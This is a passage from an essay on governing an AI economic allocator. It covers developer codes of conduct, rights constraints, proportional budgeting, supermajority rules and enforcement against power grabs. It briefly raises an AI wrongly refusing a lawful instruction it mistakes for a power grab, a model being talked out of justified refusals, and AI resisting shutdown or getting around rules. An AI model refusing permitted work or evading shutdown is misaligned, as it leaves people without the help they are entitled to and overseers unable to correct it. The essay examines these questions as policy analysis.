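The US government has accused a developer of having too much influence over its own models. Anthropic wanted assurances that Claude would not be used for autonomous weapons or the mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. On 25 September 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) reports that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk.

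A month earlier, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court for a rehearing (The Next Web, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

The majority's concern would also apply to an AI allocator. A developer that trains and updates a model can change its behaviour in ways a customer may not notice, like the engineer who made overestimates count double. A finance ministry would be unwise to let a private company adjust the smoke tax whenever it liked. Anthropic stated its restrictions openly, which is different from secretly altering a model. But the government can reply that a company willing to restrict its customers in a contract might also do so in the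 software.

Removing the developer's influence also gives the customer more power. If a ministry could use Max without the developer's restrictions, a corrupt minister would face one less obstacle. So the dispute is partly about whether the developer or the customer should be able to bend the system's objective, when neither can fully check the system.

### What developers have written

Suppose a finance minister secretly tells an AI allocator to give lower welfare weights to districts that voted for the opposition. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft have all published documents about how their models should behave, and those documents differ.

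The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 tells the model to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic makes the request. It compares Claude to the soldiers and officials who had to cooperate for past power grabs to succeed. Claude should judge legitimacy by whether the process is fair, the power remains accountable and the action is open, and the minister's order fails all three tests.

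OpenAI's Model Spec relies more on a chain of command. The company's rules come first, then instructions from the business or agency that deploys the model, then those from the user. Here the ministry would be deploying the model, so the model would normally follow the ministry's instructions unless one of OpenAI's rules forbade it. One might, since a 2025 version of the Spec commits OpenAI to not letting its models be used to erode participation in civic processes. OpenAI's 2018 charter also promises to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power", but that is more a promise about the company's conduct than an instruction to a model.

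*Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, 2026) reports that Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct puts human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. The draft requires models to accept being shut down and to fail at a task rather than get around the rules. These requirements are useful protection against an AI that pursues its own aims, but they help much less against the minister, because the minister is a human in control.

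Both approaches have drawbacks. A model that can refuse a corrupt minister may also refuse an honest one, if it mistakes a lawful change in the weights for a power grab. Customers talked Claude into discounts when it ran a shop, which suggests that a clever official might also talk a model out of a justified refusal. An obedient model wouldn't refuse the honest minister, but its conduct would then depend on who is allowed to give it orders.

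These documents also leave a lot of power with the companies. Each company can revise its rules without a public vote, and outsiders can't easily tell how closely a model follows them. Microsoft had not yet used its draft in training when the draft was published. Anthropic's constitution covers its general-access models and says that some models built for specialised purposes don't fully fit it. An AI that set a country's taxes could well be one of those.

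## What limits could keep the objective from becoming tyrannical?

The company, minister or legislative majority that writes an AI allocator's objective can usually rewrite it. People who have to live with the results would want some limits that are harder to change than the objective. The main candidates are individual rights, guaranteed shares for minorities, equal purchasing power, constitutional voting rules and narrower authority for the AI. They protect against different dangers, and most have drawbacks.

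### Rights the objective can't override

An AI that maximises total welfare will ruin a few people if enough others gain a little. A side constraint prevents this by forbidding certain actions, however much they would advance the objective. The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick, who made the idea famous in 1974, distinguished it from minimising rights violations. Suppose people have a right not to have their heating cut off in winter, and a saboteur threatens to cut off three households unless the AI cuts off a fourth. An AI that minimised violations would cut off the fourth, while an AI under a side constraint would refuse, even though three households would then lose their heating.

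Nozick argues that when you put up with an hour at the dentist to avoid worse pain later, you get the benefit, but when an official makes you suffer for the good of society, other people get it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* replies that people who want to maximise total welfare can accept this and still think that a large gain to one person justifies a small loss to another. It adds that Nozick never explains why rights should prevail in every case except, perhaps, where respecting them would lead to "catastrophic moral horror". That exception could matter a great deal for an AI that controls a country's food. Somebody would have to define a catastrophe, and a ruler who wanted to suspend people's rights would have a reason to define it loosely.

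In one chapter Nozick also allows people to override some rights without consent if they compensate the victim in full. Suppose an AI planning a railway could save $400,000 by demolishing a house on the route. Similar houses sell for $300,000, but the owner was born there and would need $500,000 to be as well off as before. Paying the owner in full would exceed the saving, so the demolition would go ahead only if the AI could pay something closer to the market price. Whether the right protects the owner therefore depends on the AI's estimate of the owner's loss.

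Nozick's list of rights would forbid nearly everything Max does, because he thought the state should only protect people from force, theft and fraud and enforce contracts. Designers could keep the form of his idea but choose different constraints, such as a guaranteed minimum. In the earlier example, a ruler had a welfare weight of 99 against everyone else's 1, and got 99 of the 100 units. If a constraint guarantees the others 20 units, the ruler gets 80. Lowering that guarantee by one unit would raise the score by 99/80 − 1/20, or about 1.19 points, which is the constraint's shadow price. Producing one more unit of the good would raise the score by about 1.24 points, so the ruler has almost as much reason to weaken the guarantee as to increase production.

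A guaranteed minimum can also become impossible to meet. If a bad harvest leaves only 15 units, nobody can get 20. A ban on seizing people's belongings doesn't have this problem, because the AI can always comply by not taking anything. A guaranteed minimum therefore needs a second rule for shortages, such as equal rations, or the AI will go back to its weights of 99 and 1 when people most need protection.

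### Sen's liberal paradox

Some rights protect people from a majority that wants to run their private lives. Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, gives the example of someone who wants pink walls when most of the community prefers white. Pigovian Max could easily violate such a right. If 1,000 neighbours would each pay $1 to be rid of the pink, Max could count this as a $1,000 externality and add a $1,000 tax to the paint. An owner who would pay at most $500 for pink walls would then have to keep them white.

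Sen proved that even a very weak protection against this can conflict with Pareto efficiency. His best-known example involves a prude, a lewd man and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The prude most wants nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the lewd man read it. The lewd man most wants the prude to have to read it, but would rather read it himself than have it go unread.

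Suppose each man has the right to decide whether he reads the book or nobody does. Under these rights, "nobody reads it" ranks above "the prude reads it", and "the lewd man reads it" ranks above "nobody reads it". But both men prefer "the prude reads it" to "the lewd man reads it", so the three outcomes form a cycle. An AI that respected their rights would give the lewd man the book, but an AI that maximized a positively weighted sum of their welfare never would, because both men would be happier if the prude had it.

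Nozick, whom Mezzetti quotes, answers that rights "set the constraints within which a social choice is to be made" rather than rank outcomes. Rights remove some options, and the objective ranks the rest. This gets rid of the cycle, but the prude and the lewd man still end up with an outcome that both like less than another. They could fix that with a contract requiring the prude to read the book and the lewd man to leave it alone. Someone would then have to check that the prude was reading, which would intrude on his privacy.

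A better solution is to leave meddlesome preferences out of the objective. But Parson wants Max to count what people care about beyond themselves, such as the welfare of villagers downstream. Designers could count a wish that the villagers were healthier and ignore a wish that they dressed differently. Some cases would still be hard, such as a neighbour's loud prayers, but the pink walls would be protected. With that restriction, Sen's theorem is much less of a problem for an AI allocator, because the efficiency lost is mostly people's satisfaction at controlling each other.

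A more demanding idea of freedom doesn't avoid the paradox. The philosopher Philip Pettit thinks you are unfree if somebody has the power to interfere with you at will, even if they never use it. People living under a kindly ruler with an AI allocator seem unfree in this sense. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* argues that Pettit's account has nearly the same formal structure as Sen's and runs into a version of the same conflict.

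### Shares in proportion to numbers

Individual rights protect people from particular harms, but a minority can keep all its rights and still get nothing from the public budget. Suppose 100 people share a budget of 100. Sixty want only good A, say sports grounds, and 40 want only good B, say libraries. Each person's welfare equals the amount spent on the good they want.

| Rule | Spent on A | Spent on B | Total welfare | Loss from the maximum |
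|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority rule or the plain sum | 100 | 0 | 6,000 | None |
| Highest product of everyone's welfare | 60 | 40 | 5,200 | 13% |
| Maximin | 50 | 50 | 5,000 | 17% |

The product is a^60 × b^40, where a and b are the amounts spent on A and B. Its logarithm, 60 ln a + 40 ln b, is the formula from the two-person example with weights of 60 and 40. Maximizing it therefore gives each group spending in proportion to its size. The last column shows what Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, call the "price of fairness", a term from a 2011 paper by Dimitris Bertsimas and two colleagues.

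In *The Core of the Participatory Budgeting Problem*, Fain, Goel and Munagala (2016) propose a test for budgets like this one. A division is in the core if no group could take its proportional share of the money and spend it in a way that every member of the group prefers. Majority rule fails the test because it gives A everything, and the 40 library supporters could take their 40 units and build libraries. Maximin fails too, because A's 60 supporters could take their 60 units and spend more on A than the 50 it gets under maximin. The only division in the core in this example is 60 for A and 40 for B. Neither group can do better alone, and a mixed group would need more than 60 units for A and more than 40 for B, which exceeds the whole budget.

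Personal prices can lead to the same result. Suppose everyone has 1 unit of money. Each sports supporter pays 1/60 for every unit of A and nothing for B, and each library supporter pays 1/40 for every unit of B and nothing for A. Everyone can afford 60 of A and 40 of B, nobody can afford a combination they would prefer, and the payments cover the cost. Economists call this a Lindahl equilibrium, and it is always in the core. So an AI that can charge people different prices could use them to protect a minority as well as to exploit one.

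This approach also seems practical. Fain and colleagues tested it on real votes from participatory budgeting, in which residents decide how to spend part of a public budget, and computed the core efficiently. *Computing Lindahl Equilibrium for Public Goods with and without Funding Caps* (2025) proves that a division with nearly the highest product is also nearly in the core. This is useful because an AI may not find the exact best division for a large problem.

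An Italian tax programme shows why people might want such a rule. Taxpayers can direct 0.5 per cent of their income tax to an organisation of their choice, and in 2017 more than 10 million people directed over €300 million. *Funding Public Projects* (Brandl, Brandt and colleagues, 2020) considers what would happen if taxpayers could list several organisations they approved of. An AI that maximised total welfare would give all the money to the most popular organisation, and anyone who disliked it would have little reason to take part. The paper proves that under the product rule, contributing an extra €10 raises the total for the organisations on your list by at least €10.

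People can still gain by lying about what they like. Suppose two people share 100 units. The first gets 2 points from each unit spent on a library and 1 from each unit spent on a park, while the second cares only about the park. The product rule spends everything on the park, which gives the first person 100 points. If she pretends to dislike parks, it spends 50 units on each, and her true score rises to 150. A loyal Mini-Max would soon discover this. Brandl and colleagues cite a proof that every efficient method except dictatorship can reward lying in this way.

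The core gives less protection when projects are all or nothing. If a sports centre and a library each cost 100, the 40 library supporters can't build anything with 40 units, so giving the majority its sports centre passes the core's test. Even finding a set of projects in the core can be difficult. For elections that choose several winners, *Nash Core in Multiwinner Election* (2026) proves that one exists with up to eight voters, so the proof doesn't cover a national electorate. The government could instead let the library supporters choose four in every ten projects over time.

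A more serious problem is that small groups can have expensive needs. If one person in 1,000 needs a treatment that costs 20 times an equal share of the budget, proportionality guarantees that person only one share. The model used by Brandl and colleagues also assumes that no project makes anyone worse off. That assumption fails if the 60 spend their share on a waste incinerator next to the other 40's homes, and a generous library budget doesn't reduce the pollution. Proportional shares protect well against a majority that takes the whole budget, but people also need guaranteed minimums and protection from harm.

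### Equal purchasing power

Designers could avoid choosing welfare weights by giving everyone the same amount of money. In 1981 the philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined shipwrecked people who auction off an island's resources among themselves. Each starts with the same number of clamshells to use as money, and the auction continues until the division is envy-free, meaning nobody would rather have someone else's share.

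Suppose two people have 100 tokens each and bid for 100 units of housing and 100 of travel. One spends 75 tokens on housing and 25 on travel, and the other does the reverse. Bids for each good total 100 tokens, so each unit costs 1 token. The first person gets 75 units of housing and 25 of travel, the second gets 25 and 75, and neither wants to swap. Both are happier than if an official had given them 50 units of each good.

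Like Negishi's market, the auction isn't neutral. With these preferences, it divides the goods as an AI would if it maximised the product of the two people's welfare, counting them equally. But the auction's equality is easier to check. A minister who lowered the opposition's welfare weights could hide the change in a file, but opposition voters would notice if they received 80 tokens when others had 100. The minister could still keep the best resources out of the auction.

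Tomašev and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Google DeepMind, apply the idea to markets in which AI agents trade for their users. Each user's agent would get the same amount of virtual currency to spend on bids for computing power, data or priority for urgent tasks. If two agents wanted the same holiday flat, one could let the other have it in return for currency, then spend that currency later on something its user cared about more.

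Giving agents equal currency doesn't make them equally good at using it. A more capable agent may bid more cleverly, and early research suggests that better assistants negotiate better deals. People who have no agent, or don't want one, would need another way to take part.

Equal purchasing power also ignores unequal needs. A person who spends half of her tokens on a wheelchair and medicine has only half left for everything else. Dworkin proposed asking how much insurance people would have bought if they had all faced the same risk of disability, then taxing everyone to fund that much cover. The amount depends on how cautious people would have been, so designers who chose an auction to avoid arguing about welfare would still have to argue about it, though for a smaller part of the economy.

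### Rules for changing the objective

Constitutions often protect minorities by requiring more than a simple majority for important changes. James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock explained the trade-off in 1962. When more people have to agree, you are less likely to suffer from a decision you opposed, but decisions take longer. Buchanan and Tullock thought the required majority should be larger where a bad decision could do more harm, which is a good reason to require a large majority for decisions about an AI allocator's objective.

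A two-thirds rule would block the earlier measure that gave 60 people a small gain and 40 a large loss, but not the one that 95 people supported and that ruined five. Protecting those five by vote alone would require a nearly unanimous vote, so a side constraint protects very small minorities better.

Requiring larger majorities also makes the objective harder to manipulate. The chair who led three voters from package A to package D, which they all liked less, needed only a majority at each step. If every change needed all three votes, none of those steps would pass, but the voters could still move from D back to A. Joseph Greenberg proved in 1979 that, under standard assumptions, if voters are setting four numbers at once and any change needs more than 80 per cent of the votes, there is at least one package that no such majority would vote to replace. Andrew Caplin and Barry Nalebuff showed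 in 1988 that 64 per cent is enough if opinion is concentrated around the middle.

The main objection is that such rules entrench whatever objective comes first. Under unanimity, the three voters would be stuck with whichever of A, B or C they started with. Suppose the first objective gives 34 people in every 100 a welfare weight of 3 and everyone else a weight of 1. With logarithmic welfare, the 34 get about 61 per cent of the goods, and under a two-thirds rule they can block any change sought by the majority they exploit.

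Germany put a limit on government borrowing into its constitution in 2009, and changing it takes a two-thirds majority. After the February 2025 election, the likely governing parties feared that opponents could block a change in the new parliament. So in March they called back the outgoing parliament, which loosened the limit. The two-thirds requirement had made the limit hard to change, but it hadn't stopped a determined majority from choosing when to vote.

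Letting a simple majority raise a guaranteed minimum but requiring two-thirds to lower it could help entrench protections without entrenching privileges, because legislators can tell whether a change raises or lowers the minimum. The same rule doesn't work for welfare weights. Only the ratios between weights matter, so raising one group's weight has the same effect as lowering everybody else's.

An expiry date gives the advantage to people who want change, because the objective lapses unless the legislature renews it. But people who would gain from the lapse have a reason to block renewal. A steelworks, for example, would save money every day that Max couldn't collect the smoke tax. Disagreement can also shut down the whole system, as happened to much of the US government for 43 days in 2025 when Congress didn't renew its funding. Expiry is safest for Pigovian Max, since trade could continue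 while the legislature argued. Parson suggests periodic revision, which is milder. If his four numbers stay in force until legislators agree on new ones, the economy keeps running, but the status quo regains its advantage.

### Giving the AI less to control

Limiting what the AI can do protects people even when its objective is bad. Pigovian Max can only adjust prices, but Parson warns that if it could set a different price for each person and transaction, it could control what people earned and what they could buy, which he calls "individualized tyranny". In his example, this might begin with a reasonable idea, an "unhappy worker tax" on firms whose managers make their workers miserable. But if Max can penalise abusive managers, someone will want it to penalise people who are grumpy, look strange or have unpopular religious beliefs.

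A rule that everyone pays the same price for the same product would prevent the most direct form of this. It would also restore the single rate that makes McGuire and Olson's tax model reassuring about majorities. But Max couldn't charge poor buyers less, so any help for them would have to come through their incomes. A hostile majority could still tax a minority's food or clothing, so a second rule would have to limit each tax to the harm the product does.

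Parson also considers smaller versions of Max. One would cover only firms above a certain size, and another only industries that pollute heavily or have a lot of market power. A third, Capital Max, would control only investment, perhaps by offering firms loans alongside private lenders. Suppose Capital Max charges a coal firm 12 per cent interest because of its pollution, and a newspaper 12 per cent because the government dislikes it. If a private bank lends to both at 7 per cent, the newspaper escapes an abuse, but the coal firm also escapes a justified charge.

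For this reason, Parson thinks Max's authority over the transactions it covers must be exclusive. Governments would have to suppress black markets and adjust prices at the border so that people couldn't avoid Max's taxes by shopping elsewhere. This counts against having several allocators compete for the same customers. Different regions could still have their own allocators, with border adjustments between them, though these might learn to coordinate like the landlords who used RealPage.

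Parson's idea of starting with communities that choose to join would naturally give people a right to leave, but leaving helps some people much more than others. Suppose a community has two members, who produce 80 and 20 units, and its AI gives each of them 50. If the richer member can leave and keep her 80, the community must offer her at least 80 to stay, which leaves at most 20 for the other. The right to leave protects people from exploitation, but it gives little protection to anyone who has nothing to take with them, and it limits how much a community can do for its poorest members.

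Explanation and appeal would help people who have to stay. Parson wants people harmed by Max's decisions to get an explanation, an independent review and, where they deserve it, a correction or compensation. But if 50 million people each make ten purchases a day and challenge one price in a million, reviewers will receive 500 cases a day, so they would do better to group similar complaints and correct the underlying estimate.

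Appeals also work better against mistakes than against a bad objective. If Max overestimates the smoke from your factory, a reviewer can measure it again. But if the legislature has given your district half the usual welfare weight, the reviewer may find that Max calculated your price correctly. You would win only if the reviewer could overrule the objective under a side constraint, such as a ban on weighting people by where they live.

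### Who would enforce the limits?

A limit binds only if someone with independent power can enforce it. The Soviet constitution of 1936 guaranteed freedom of speech and protection from arbitrary arrest. Over the next two years, the state shot nearly 700,000 people. No court, legislature or army was independent enough of Stalin to make him obey the constitution. Even the right to leave needs someone to defend it. Roughly three million people left East Germany before its government built the Berlin Wall in 1961 to stop the exodus.

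Limits can work when other people are able and willing to act. In December 2024 the South Korean president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. The constitution requires a president to lift martial law if a majority of the assembly demands it. Lawmakers climbed fences to get into the building, and 190 of them voted unanimously to end martial law. Some soldiers were reluctant to use force, and Yoon lifted martial law within hours.

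Designers could write the limits on an AI allocator into its software and require several keys to change them. A ministry, a court and a randomly selected jury of the kind Kasy proposes could each hold one. This would stop a minister from changing the limits alone, provided the minister couldn't appoint the other keyholders or replace the system with one that didn't require their keys. The court would need its own engineers and access to the logs, or it wouldn't know when to refuse a change. A ruler who no longer needed people's work, as in the tax model with machines, would have less to lose by ignoring all these safeguards.

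The people who enforce the limits have to live in the economy the AI controls. The US constitution forbids Congress from cutting a federal judge's pay because, as Alexander Hamilton wrote in 1788, "a power over a man's subsistence amounts to a power over his will". An AI that set every price could leave a judge's salary alone but double her rent. Judges, auditors and journalists would therefore need homes, electricity and computers at prices the AI couldn't change.
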